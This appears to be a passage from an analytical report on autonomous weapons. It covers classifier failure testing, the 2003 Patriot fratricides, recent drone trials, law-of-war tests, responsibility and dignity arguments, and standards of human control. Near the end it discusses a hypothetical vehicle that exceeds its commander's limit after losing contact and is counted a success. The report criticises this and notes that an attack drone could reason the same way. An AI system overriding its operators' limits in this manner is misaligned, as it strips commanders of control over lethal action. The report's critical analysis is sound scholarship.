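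The team mainly wanted to automate the search for the causes of such errors, which people now do by looking through the failures one by one. Their method uses a vision-language model, which converts images and text into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. The software subtracts the average list for each type of vehicle from the list for each image of that type, which is meant to leave a description of the surroundings. It then groups similar images, and a second model describes each group in five words. If accuracy is low for a group whose description includes "snow", an analyst knows to improve the system's performance in snow.

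The method worked best on photographs of dogs. When the researchers added artificial snow, rain, blur and black bars, a dog-breed classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 38 per cent, and the software sorted the images largely by type of damage. On undamaged photographs, the software found one group on which the classifier did poorly, with 71 per cent accuracy. The group's description mentioned clutter and blur, but the group had only 14 images, so the low score reflects just four errors and could easily be chance.

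The groups of Ukrainian images mostly matched the videos the images came from. The worst group contained 57 images, almost all from the second video, and its five-word description left out the poor picture quality. Alblas and colleagues acknowledge that a glance at the file records would have shown the same thing. They conclude that such methods are "not yet suitable" for fully automatic testing but could help human analysts decide where to look.

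Another weakness of the military experiment was that it used the classifier being tested to sort the images into groups. If that model cannot distinguish two conditions, it may misclassify vehicles in one of them and also fail to group those images separately. It would be better to sort the images with an independent model.

### One fault in every copy

Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. If a hundred pilots judge the same target, some will get it right, and the rest will get it wrong in different ways.

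Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission. On average one fails, whatever the cause. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more drones fail is less than one in a million. If they all come from one software fault that certain weather triggers, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail at once. Testing drones one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, because each drone has the same failure rate in both.

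During a US Navy exercise in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software failed to follow their instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Personnel were towing them to shore until nine the next morning. The failures probably had a shared cause, because if each boat had a separate 1-in-20 chance of breaking down that night, the odds of 12 doing so together would be less than one in a quadrillion. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force" unless someone corrected the software configuration immediately. The Wall Street Journal obtained the report, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes it. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

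Going idle is a fairly safe way for a boat to fail. A shared error in target recognition would be worse, because every drone in a swarm could attack the same wrong kind of vehicle. An army could run different software on different drones, but it would have to pay for and test each version. A cheaper precaution is to install an update on a few drones first.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of a highly automated weapon surprising its users involves Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, and is more than 20 years old. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a Cold War system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly aircraft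 also use. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had warned colleagues about this in 1992. *Patriot Wars* gives his personal views after more than 35 years of working with the system.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defence system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Patriot missiles also hit two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

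Patriot's two errors were rare relative to the number of flights but common relative to the number of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one in 20,000. A test with 300 friendly flights would have had about a 1.5 per cent chance of revealing a fault that rare. But by Hawley's count, Patriot engaged only 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 60 fire units operating, Patriot had millions of chances to mistake an aircraft for a missile, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

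The first victim was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several small failures combined. Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for this classification were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The jet's identification transponder did not answer Patriot's encrypted query, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Patriot could also have sent an unencrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes.

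The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. A US Central Command investigation found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

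Separate tests of the radar, the transponder and the crew could have missed the risk of this accident because the safeguards were connected. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left the crew with a poorer picture of the airspace and may also explain why they lacked the codes. Five independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in 100,000 times, but a shared cause can make that more likely.

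After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target. In Hawley's account, this precaution led to the next accident. In April, interference produced a false missile track on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor locked onto a US Navy F/A-18.

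*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports from the official findings that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The extra people did not provide independent checks because they were all looking at data from Patriot's radars and software.

A spokesman for Raytheon, which builds Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. That may be true, but it also shows why reliability is not enough. The launcher responded to the ready command as its software required, but the officer who gave the command did not foresee the response.

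More testing would have helped only if someone had acted on the results. Many training exercises had already shown that the encrypted identification system performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. Near misses had also been reported in the 1991 Gulf War, but Hawley writes that the Army was too pleased with Patriot after that war to worry about them. The Army later changed its training and added oversight, yet similar errors occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events didn't follow the script.

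The Air Force then imposed a binding limit by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, although the weapon still worked. The restriction did no harm in that war because Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent US trials have produced many failures. The published accounts describe craft that did not move, fly or communicate as intended, but none describes a weapon choosing the wrong target. The trials therefore provide little evidence about targeting errors, which are the most important mistakes to predict.

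In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a naval test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which involved boats from the US companies Saronic and BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

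The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. In June 2026, a Saronic boat rescued a helicopter crew from the sea, apparently a first for a US Navy drone boat (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*). The rescue shows that the boat can do useful work, but a single rescue, like a single collision, is a poor basis for estimating how often it fails.

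Anduril has given the fullest reply to its critics. Besides the idle boats, reporters found that one of its Altius drones had fallen 2.4 km during a test in Florida and that a Ghost X reconnaissance helicopter had spun to the ground in Germany. The company replied, "we do fail … a lot" (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). It said that it runs thousands of tests a year, that engineers fixed a software fault in the boats before testing resumed, and that soldiers later flew Ghost X successfully in the same exercise.

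It is fair to ask how many tests were run as well as how many ended in crashes, but thousands of tests across many products and software versions cannot be pooled into one failure rate. Each fix also creates a slightly different system, and results from the old version apply to the new one only if the change was as small as the engineers believe. Anduril says that an Altius flew successfully two days after engineers corrected a launch fault. By the earlier formula, one successful flight is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

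Failures have not always slowed purchases. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a General Atomics jet drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed because of a fault in a newly designed autopilot, according to the company's aircraft president (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). In June the US Air Force awarded its first production contracts for such aircraft to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By December, a YFQ-42 had fired a missile from its internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The target existed only as data, so the exercise tested the missile launch rather than the ability to recognise an enemy.

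The engineers may well have fixed the autopilot properly, in which case waiting longer would have gained nothing. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, called on the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous systems, as Ceder (2026) reports in *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*.

### Test longer or learn in the field

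The Pentagon rates new technology on a scale from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They want separate checks on the data, on the operators' training and on whether the test evidence justifies trust. They expect safety-critical functions to need thousands of simulated sorties or other test cases. They concede that this would delay deployment, but think the consequences of failure in combat justify the delay.

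Even thousands of test cases would be too few for a strict standard. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 cases without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 1,000. Simulation makes it practical to run more cases, but the results are useful only to the extent that the simulated world resembles the real one.

The opposing argument is that some faults appear only in war. Anduril says that its Altius and Ghost drones struggled against jamming early in the war in Ukraine. Its engineers worked beside Ukrainian units and redesigned Ghost into Ghost X, which later met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests. The company cites the view that "an 85 percent solution" that soldiers have now is better than a perfect one that arrives too late.

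Delaying a new weapon to test it can lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose existing weapons accidentally kill ten civilians a month in some sector and a new one would kill four. Six months of testing would result in 36 more deaths. But if the new weapon would kill 15 a month, the same delay would prevent 30 deaths. Supporters of early use have to assume that the untested weapon would kill fewer civilians than the existing ones, which is one of the things the tests are meant to determine.

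The argument for learning in the field is strongest when failures do little harm and are easy to see. When a reconnaissance drone crashes, its operators know at once, they have lost only a drone, and engineers can examine the wreck. An attack drone that is out of contact when it strikes destroys itself and sends back no video. If it hits the wrong truck 100 km behind the front, its developers may never find out about the mistake or learn from it. An 85 per cent solution is also useful in a scout that completes that share of its flights, but a weapon that chooses the right target 85 per cent of the time attacks the wrong one in about one strike out of seven.

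Armies could get much of the benefit of field experience without letting the software strike. On ordinary piloted missions, the software could record which target it would have attacked while the pilot decides, and analysts could compare the two choices. This would test the software against real jamming, camouflage and weather. Ukraine flies enough drones to collect 30,000 comparisons within days, although people would have to label the footage and many flights would resemble one another. The resulting failure rate would apply only until the software was updated or Russian camouflage changed.

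## Human judgement, responsibility and the law of war

When software and a pilot choose different targets, somebody has to decide which of them was wrong, partly by applying the law of war. Its main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the treaty's most basic rule, that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, is also customary law and so binds every state.

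### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction limits attacks to combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A working tank normally qualifies, but a burnt-out one does not because attacking it offers no military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one.

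Engineers must set a numerical threshold for doubt in software, and the Protocol does not specify one. Suppose they let a drone attack anyone whom a well-calibrated classifier gives a probability of at least 0.9 of being a combatant. Among people given a probability of exactly 0.9, one in ten is a civilian. Whether to require 0.99 instead is a legal and moral decision, even if an engineer makes it by changing a software setting.

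Proportionality matters when the target is lawful but civilians are nearby. An attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If *H* is the expected harm and *A* the advantage, the rule resembles

*H* ≤ *kA*,

but nobody has agreed on units for *A* or a value for *k*. As Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, points out, legal interpretations rely instead on "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable commander would do. Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, adds that the value of a target keeps changing. A bridge is worth more an hour before enemy tanks cross it than a day later.

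The rule also applies to an attack as a whole, not to each shot. Suppose 20 drones attack a depot and each strike is expected to kill 0.2 civilians, or four in total. If three hits would destroy the depot, the other 17 strikes add 3.4 expected deaths for almost no advantage. Software that assesses only its own drone's strike would miss this.

The law of war requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, regards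 these as clear standards of conduct, although their wording is flexible because misjudgements are inevitable.

### A soldier, a farmer and a tank

Suppose a soldier in a trench drops his rifle and raises his hands as a drone approaches. The Protocol protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also protects anyone the attacker should have recognised as surrendering, so failing to notice is not automatically an excuse.

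The surrender gesture is hard to see. With the wide-angle camera described earlier, a raised arm 10 cm thick is about one pixel wide at 300 m. At 30 m it is about nine pixels wide, but a drone flying at 110 km/h is then only a second away. The gesture is also ambiguous, since a man may raise his arms to climb out of the trench. An unconscious soldier, whom the law also protects, can look just like one taking cover.

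A drone cannot take prisoners, but this does not make it lawful to attack someone who is surrendering. When soldiers capture people they cannot evacuate, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to release the captives. An enemy might exploit a drone that always breaks off its attack when someone raises their hands. The Protocol prohibits feigning surrender to kill, injure or capture someone, but a designer cannot rely on the enemy to obey this rule.

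Suppose a farmer walks along the edge of a field with a rifle. Software that identifies soldiers by their weapons, as Russian software reportedly does, would treat him as a target. But civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) summarises the ICRC's three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause the harm directly, in one step. And its purpose must be to support one side against the other.

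A farmer who carries the rifle to scare off wolves meets none of these conditions. If he shoots a looter in self-defence, he causes direct harm, but not on behalf of either side. If he sells grain to an army, he helps its war effort, but several steps separate the grain from any harm. He meets all three conditions only if he attacks a patrol on the enemy's behalf. These farmers look the same from the air until one of them fires, so a sharper camera would not distinguish them.

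A lone tank in an empty desert is a much easier case. It is military by nature, and with no civilians nearby *H* is zero, so almost any military advantage is enough. The attacker still has to check that the tank belongs to the enemy, that it works and that its crew is not surrendering. Heyns agrees that autonomous weapons are most likely to comply with the law where there are no civilians, but argues that the machine is not really applying the law there, because the person who chose the place has already made the decisions about distinction and proportionality.

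That person's judgement also goes out of date. Suppose civilians turn up in a patch of desert at an average rate of 0.02 arrivals an hour. The chance that some have arrived after *t* hours is

1 − *e*^(−0.02*t*),

which is 0.3 per cent after ten minutes and 21 per cent after 12 hours. If the weapon has no radio link, its commander cannot cancel the attack when a convoy of refugees appears. A short time limit and a small search area therefore do legal work that the software cannot do itself.

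### Whether machines can meet the tests

These cases support a common argument against delegating lethal decisions:

1. A machine may decide whom to attack only if it can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. Compliance takes judgement about intentions, context and military value, as well as the ability to recognise objects.
3. Machines cannot exercise that judgement.

The desert tank example shows that the machine itself does not always have to apply every rule, because a commander can sometimes ensure compliance by restricting where, when and against what the weapon operates.

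Another objection to the claim about judgement is that the Protocol prescribes an analysis but does not specify that a human must carry it out for each target. Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, replies that the law requires deliberation about the loss of life, not a calculation. On this view, even a machine that always produced the right answer would not fulfil the legal duty.

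The text partly supports Asaro, because in 1977 "those who plan or decide" could only have meant people. But he wants a human to make an informed decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, which is more than the law of war has traditionally required. As Heyns notes, commanders may target members of the enemy's forces as a category, without identifying individuals. Gunners routinely shell positions without seeing who is in them.

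Whether machines lack the judgement needed to apply the law of war depends on which machine is meant and when. In 2012 Asaro wrote that no known computer system could draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives. Language models now do this routinely. But a model that can discuss proportionality may be unable to apply it when controlling a drone, because it may lack information about who lives near the target or why the commander wants it destroyed.

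Heyns suggests a test in which experts compare the results of human and machine targeting and try to tell which is which. This would be more useful than requiring perfection, which soldiers do not achieve either. Machines would pass if they consistently matched or outperformed people, though Heyns would hold them to a higher standard than the average soldier. He expects machines to comply with the law of war in a growing number of situations as technology improves, but doubts that they will ever judge proportionality reliably.

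### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor" to constrain a weapon's actions. As Asaro describes it, programmers would translate the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints, and the governor would block any proposed action that violated them.

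The governor would depend on the software's description of the situation. If the classifier labelled the farmer a fighter, the governor would correctly apply the rule for fighters and let the weapon fire. It would therefore not catch the recognition errors that affect today's drones.

Arkin's case also rests on human weaknesses. Soldiers commit atrocities and make mistakes out of fear, fatigue and revenge, and Heyns calls their compliance with the law "appallingly low". He gives the example of a soldier who meets an unknown person and may shoot at once to survive, whereas a ground robot could move closer and shoot only if the person fired first. Suppose there are 100 such encounters, ten with fighters and 90 with civilians, and frightened soldiers shoot immediately in a fifth of cases regardless of who is there. They would kill 18 civilians. Robots that wait would kill no civilians, and the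 army would lose at most ten robots.

This is a better argument for sending a robot than for letting it decide, because the operator of a remote-controlled robot is not in front of the unknown person either and can safely wait. Anger and fatigue still affect remote operators, so they are better reasons to automate the decision. A one-way attack drone cannot return fire. It can only strike or turn away, and its designers may prefer that it strike.

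A soldier can refuse an order to kill prisoners. Software has no fear or anger, but it may have no scruples either, and every copy would carry out the same order. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who do the killing as well as their targets, make killing routine and erode moral restraint. It also argues that the case for more humane robots relies on an idealised picture of how armies would use them. These claims are partly predictions about institutions, and few armies have used such weapons for long enough to test them. But the paper is right that Arkin's argument assumes armies would program robots for restraint.

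### Who is responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects even to a machine that understands its situation perfectly. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

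1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it typically causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.

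Sparrow argues that killing people when nobody will answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He argues that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that people took seriously, and that dismantling a drone would not satisfy a grieving family. But a machine that could suffer in this way would count as a person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

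Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that act for reasons of their own, not to every weapon that meets the US definition of autonomy. He concedes that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk of a miss. A drone that attacks whatever its classifier scores above 0.8 has no reasons of its own, so the people who build and launch today's drones remain responsible for them.

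Critics dispute the argument even for future machines. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects it and concludes that autonomous weapons are not morally wrong in principle. One objection is that if a machine only carries out what people designed, those people are responsible, and if it truly makes its own decisions, it is hard to see why it cannot bear the blame.

Sparrow answers that child soldiers fall between these two possibilities. They make choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they are too young to be fully responsible. The example is good, but it also counts against his argument. People rightly blame commanders who send children into battle, partly because the children cannot bear the responsibility. The same reasoning would make a commander more answerable for launching a machine that nobody can punish.

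Another solution is for someone to accept the blame in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could take "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Punishing that person would be less unfair because they had consented. Accepting responsibility would also give them a reason to demand better testing, provided that they had the authority to stop the weapon from being deployed. Without that authority, they would take the blame for harm they had no power to prevent.

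Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that there is no gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment. They are right that somebody decided to launch it, but this does not settle how much of the outcome that person should answer for. In the earlier example of 1,500 drone launches a month, the commander can foresee one or two serious mistakes but not which drones will make them. A court could fairly ask whether the commander was reckless, but intent to kill any particular victim would be much harder to prove.

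Assigning responsibility is even harder when nobody foresaw the fault, as with the Patriot launcher that fired after an order meant only to ready it. Designers, trainers and several officers may each have contributed a little. Heyns warns that if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is. Armies can reduce this problem by naming one person who authorises each use and recording what that person knew, neither of which requires better software.

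### Death by algorithm

A third argument is that people have a right to dignity, so anyone who decides to kill them must be able to appreciate the value of a life. An algorithm cannot do this, so its decision to kill violates their dignity, even if they are lawful targets. This argument would apply even if the machine were accurate and a general had agreed to take the blame. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points and would kill without the human capacity to respect a life.

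*Autonomous weapon systems* (ICRC, 2018) presents the ICRC's position alongside those of Asaro and Heyns. Asaro wants a prohibition to preserve "human morality, dignity, justice, and law", while Heyns has called using unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". Some states have since adopted this reasoning in treaty talks.

Asaro compares the decision to kill to a court's judgment. He would reject an automated judge however well it performed, because due process includes the right to question whether a rule fits the case and to appeal to human understanding. But soldiers in combat have no such hearing, and the law does not require an enemy to give them one before shooting.

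Critics also doubt that autonomous weapons differ much from accepted ones. *Robots and Respect* (2016) responds to Sparrow's later argument that these weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants, and calls the difference illusory. An artillery shell does not appreciate the value of a life, and the gunner may know nothing about the people it kills except a grid reference. Defenders of Sparrow's argument could reply that the gunner at least decided to kill whoever was there, but a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a grid square has made a similar, though less specific, decision.

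The concept of dignity is a further difficulty. Heyns concedes that it is less clearly defined than the right to life, and Sharkey (2018) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* that other scholars have criticised campaigners for relying on it. A vaguely defined right can still be real, but it is difficult to say which weapons violate it. Heyns confines his argument to force against human beings, which leaves open whether it covers an attack on a tank with three people inside.

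The hardest objection to the dignity argument is that a ban could lead to more deaths. In the earlier example, the weapon would kill four civilians a month instead of ten, so banning it would mean six more deaths a month to spare others an undignified one. Heyns accepts this consequence and would prohibit full autonomy even if it saved many lives. His position is consistent, but people in the war zone might reasonably prefer the weapon that is less likely to kill them, even if being killed by it is undignified.

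### Contingent and principled objections

A contingent objection to autonomous weapons depends on what machines can do now, so better technology could answer it, while a principled objection would remain however good the machines became. Heyns separates the two by asking whether machines *can* target properly and whether they *should*. Asaro points out that without a principled objection, critics can only wait to see whether a clever programmer proves them wrong.

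| Objection | Could better technology answer it? |
|---|---|
| The machine cannot tell a farmer from a fighter | Partly, if it also has information about behaviour and intentions |
| It cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Disputed, because people do not agree on a correct answer to measure it against |
| Nobody can fairly take responsibility | No, and on Sparrow's account greater autonomy makes it worse, though clearer command duties might help |
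| The law requires a human to deliberate | No, only states could change or clarify the law |
| Death by algorithm violates dignity | No |

Principled objections barely constrain an army while its machines are worse than its soldiers, because it has practical reasons to keep people in charge anyway. They start to constrain it once the machines are better. Contingent objections weaken as the machines improve, so a ban that rests only on today's error rates loses its justification just as armies start to want the weapons it prohibits.

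### Control and judgement

Governments have tried to turn these concerns into standards for the human role. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares several:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | "appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
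| 42 states, 2025 | "meaningful human control" |

The categories overlap, since wider British policy also uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase has no universally accepted definition, but Hepworth and colleagues identify four elements common to earlier studies. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon must be predictable, reliable and well tested. A system of accountability must cover the weapon's whole life, from design to disposal.

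If a drone searches a grid square for tanks after losing its radio link, a commander who knew the area and the drone's weaknesses may have exercised appropriate judgement at launch under the US standard. A strict reading of meaningful human control would rule the drone out because nobody can stop it once the link is lost.

That reading would also rule out artillery, since no gunner can recall a shell. A supporter could answer that a shell lands soon after firing, roughly where the gunner aimed it, while the drone may choose a target an hour later. If so, meaningful control depends on limits of time, area and target type as well as on a stop button. Heyns similarly accepts control "at the outer edges" of the decision, as long as it is meaningful.

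Under this more flexible reading, the two standards can permit many of the same weapons. Meaningful human control still has the advantage that an inspector could check whether each of its conditions is met. "Appropriate" judgement has no fixed minimum, so the department that wants to use a weapon largely decides how much judgement is enough.

### Approval as a formality

Both standards can fail when a person approves every strike without really judging any of them. Asaro writes that someone who presses a button to authorise each attack on a list of targets "may be no better than an automaton" if they lack enough time, training or information.

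The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that the military relied heavily on target lists derived from AI. Officers reportedly approved recommendations after 20 seconds. The Israel Defense Forces replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that its systems aided human analysts rather than replacing them, and that the reported figures were "baseless in fact". The Cove treats the details as unresolved.

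If the list held 37,000 names, a figure that is also disputed, checking each for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Spending 200 seconds on each would take about 2,060 hours, or roughly one officer's working year. That is little staff time for an army compiling a list in advance, so a short approval time would reflect a staffing choice more than the pace of battle.

Other targets disappear quickly. The Cove describes a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's analysts, whom the commander has never met, spent 16 hours building the case. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes a script of five legal questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, which would leave six seconds for each question and its answer.

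More time does not guarantee better judgement. Besides automation bias, Wood and colleagues list action bias (a preference for acting over waiting) and framing effects (the way a choice is presented changes the decision). They cite earlier research rather than experiments of their own, so their evidence about officers who approve targets is indirect. The Patriot crews' trust in their system is a more direct example, but those crews were also short of time.

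What matters is how many errors the approver catches. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the approver rejects and *r* the share of correct ones that they reject by mistake. The share of approved strikes that are still wrong is

*q*(1 − *c*) / (*q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)).

How much a human in the loop reduces errors depends on how attentively that person reviews recommendations. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an approver who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones reduces the error rate among approved recommendations to 2.3 per cent. An approver who catches only 10 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 1 per cent of the correct ones reduces it only to 9.2 per cent.

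An army could measure *c* by occasionally inserting false recommendations, with safeguards to prevent a strike, and counting how many the approver rejects. This would be more informative than timing approvals or recording signatures. The result would still depend on what the approver can see. A pilot with live video can notice that a "tank" is a tractor, but an officer who receives only a name and a score has nothing to check them against. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 with the example of fighter pilots who make the final decision but base it largely on software that labels aircraft as friend or foe.

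The Cove also suggests a second authority for riskier strikes, warnings about doubtful training data and a review after each strike. A second person helps only if they have independent information, which the extra people in the Patriot shootdown lacked. The reviews could be more useful because they would show whether approvers repeatedly missed the same kind of error.

### Meaningful human command

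Hepworth and colleagues want to move the human role from control to command. They argue that constant supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam, and that it sacrifices the speed armies want from autonomy. Their proposal, "meaningful human command", would extend mission command to machine subordinates. In mission command, a practice with Prussian origins, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and the desired result, sets limits, and leaves subordinates to work out the details.

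One example is an imaginary unmanned ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers three routes. The commander picks a partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report any change of route that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision afterwards.

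This is sensible for an evacuation, because the 5 per cent limit was a preference and waiting by the tree could have killed the patient. But the vehicle exceeded an instruction when nobody could supervise it, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success. Suppose an attack drone has orders to ask before striking within 200 m of a clinic. If it loses its link and infers that the commander would want the strike, the same reasoning would let it attack without asking, even though nobody can supervise it.

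The proposal could avoid this by separating preferences, which a machine may weigh against one another, from prohibitions, which it may never override. Avoiding delay would be a preference, while attacking people who are surrendering would be prohibited. The machine would still have to recognise when a prohibition applied, so the cases of the farmer and the raised hands would remain difficult.

Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not extend to machines. They also accept that nobody may be able to predict a machine's actions in every situation, and aim to shape its decisions with constraints and training. These concessions weaken their claim that the chain of command settles who is responsible. A lieutenant given a broad order answers for how he carries it out. Because a machine cannot be held responsible in this way, its commander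 would have to answer for both the order and the machine's interpretation of it, including decisions it makes out of radio contact.

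## Government principles, reviews and the search for international rules

Governments have made many commitments about autonomous weapons. One way to compare them is by what a government would have to do to get out of each one.

| Commitment | How a government can escape it | What it now requires of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Declared principles | Ignore them, or decline to endorse the next version | Good practice, without numerical standards |
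| Internal directive | Have senior officials sign a waiver or a new directive | Testing, legal review and, for some weapons, senior approval |
| US statute | Persuade Congress to pass a new law | Mostly notices and reports to Congress |
| Treaty | Give formal notice and wait, often for six months or a year | Compliance with the general law of war |

The last two could go in either order, because US presidents have left treaties without a vote in Congress but cannot repeal a statute alone. Donald Trump, for example, left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles this way in 2019.

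### Declared principles

The US secretary of defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They require staff to use judgement and remain responsible for AI systems, take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias, and keep methods and data open to audit. Staff must also test each system for well-defined uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

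None of these principles has a threshold, so it is hard to prove that anyone has broken them. The last principle is the most concrete, but nobody can switch off a drone that has lost its radio link. Its designers could make it abort by itself, but only in response to faults it can detect.

The Pentagon wrote the principles into the 2023 directive, which required staff who work on these weapons to follow them. The congressional watchdog's October 2026 report shows that the requirement has not guaranteed compliance.

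NATO adopted six similar principles in 2021, including lawfulness, and revised its strategy in 2024. Its members have to agree on any change, but they face no penalty for ignoring the principles.

In November 2023, the US State Department issued a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia was among the 58.

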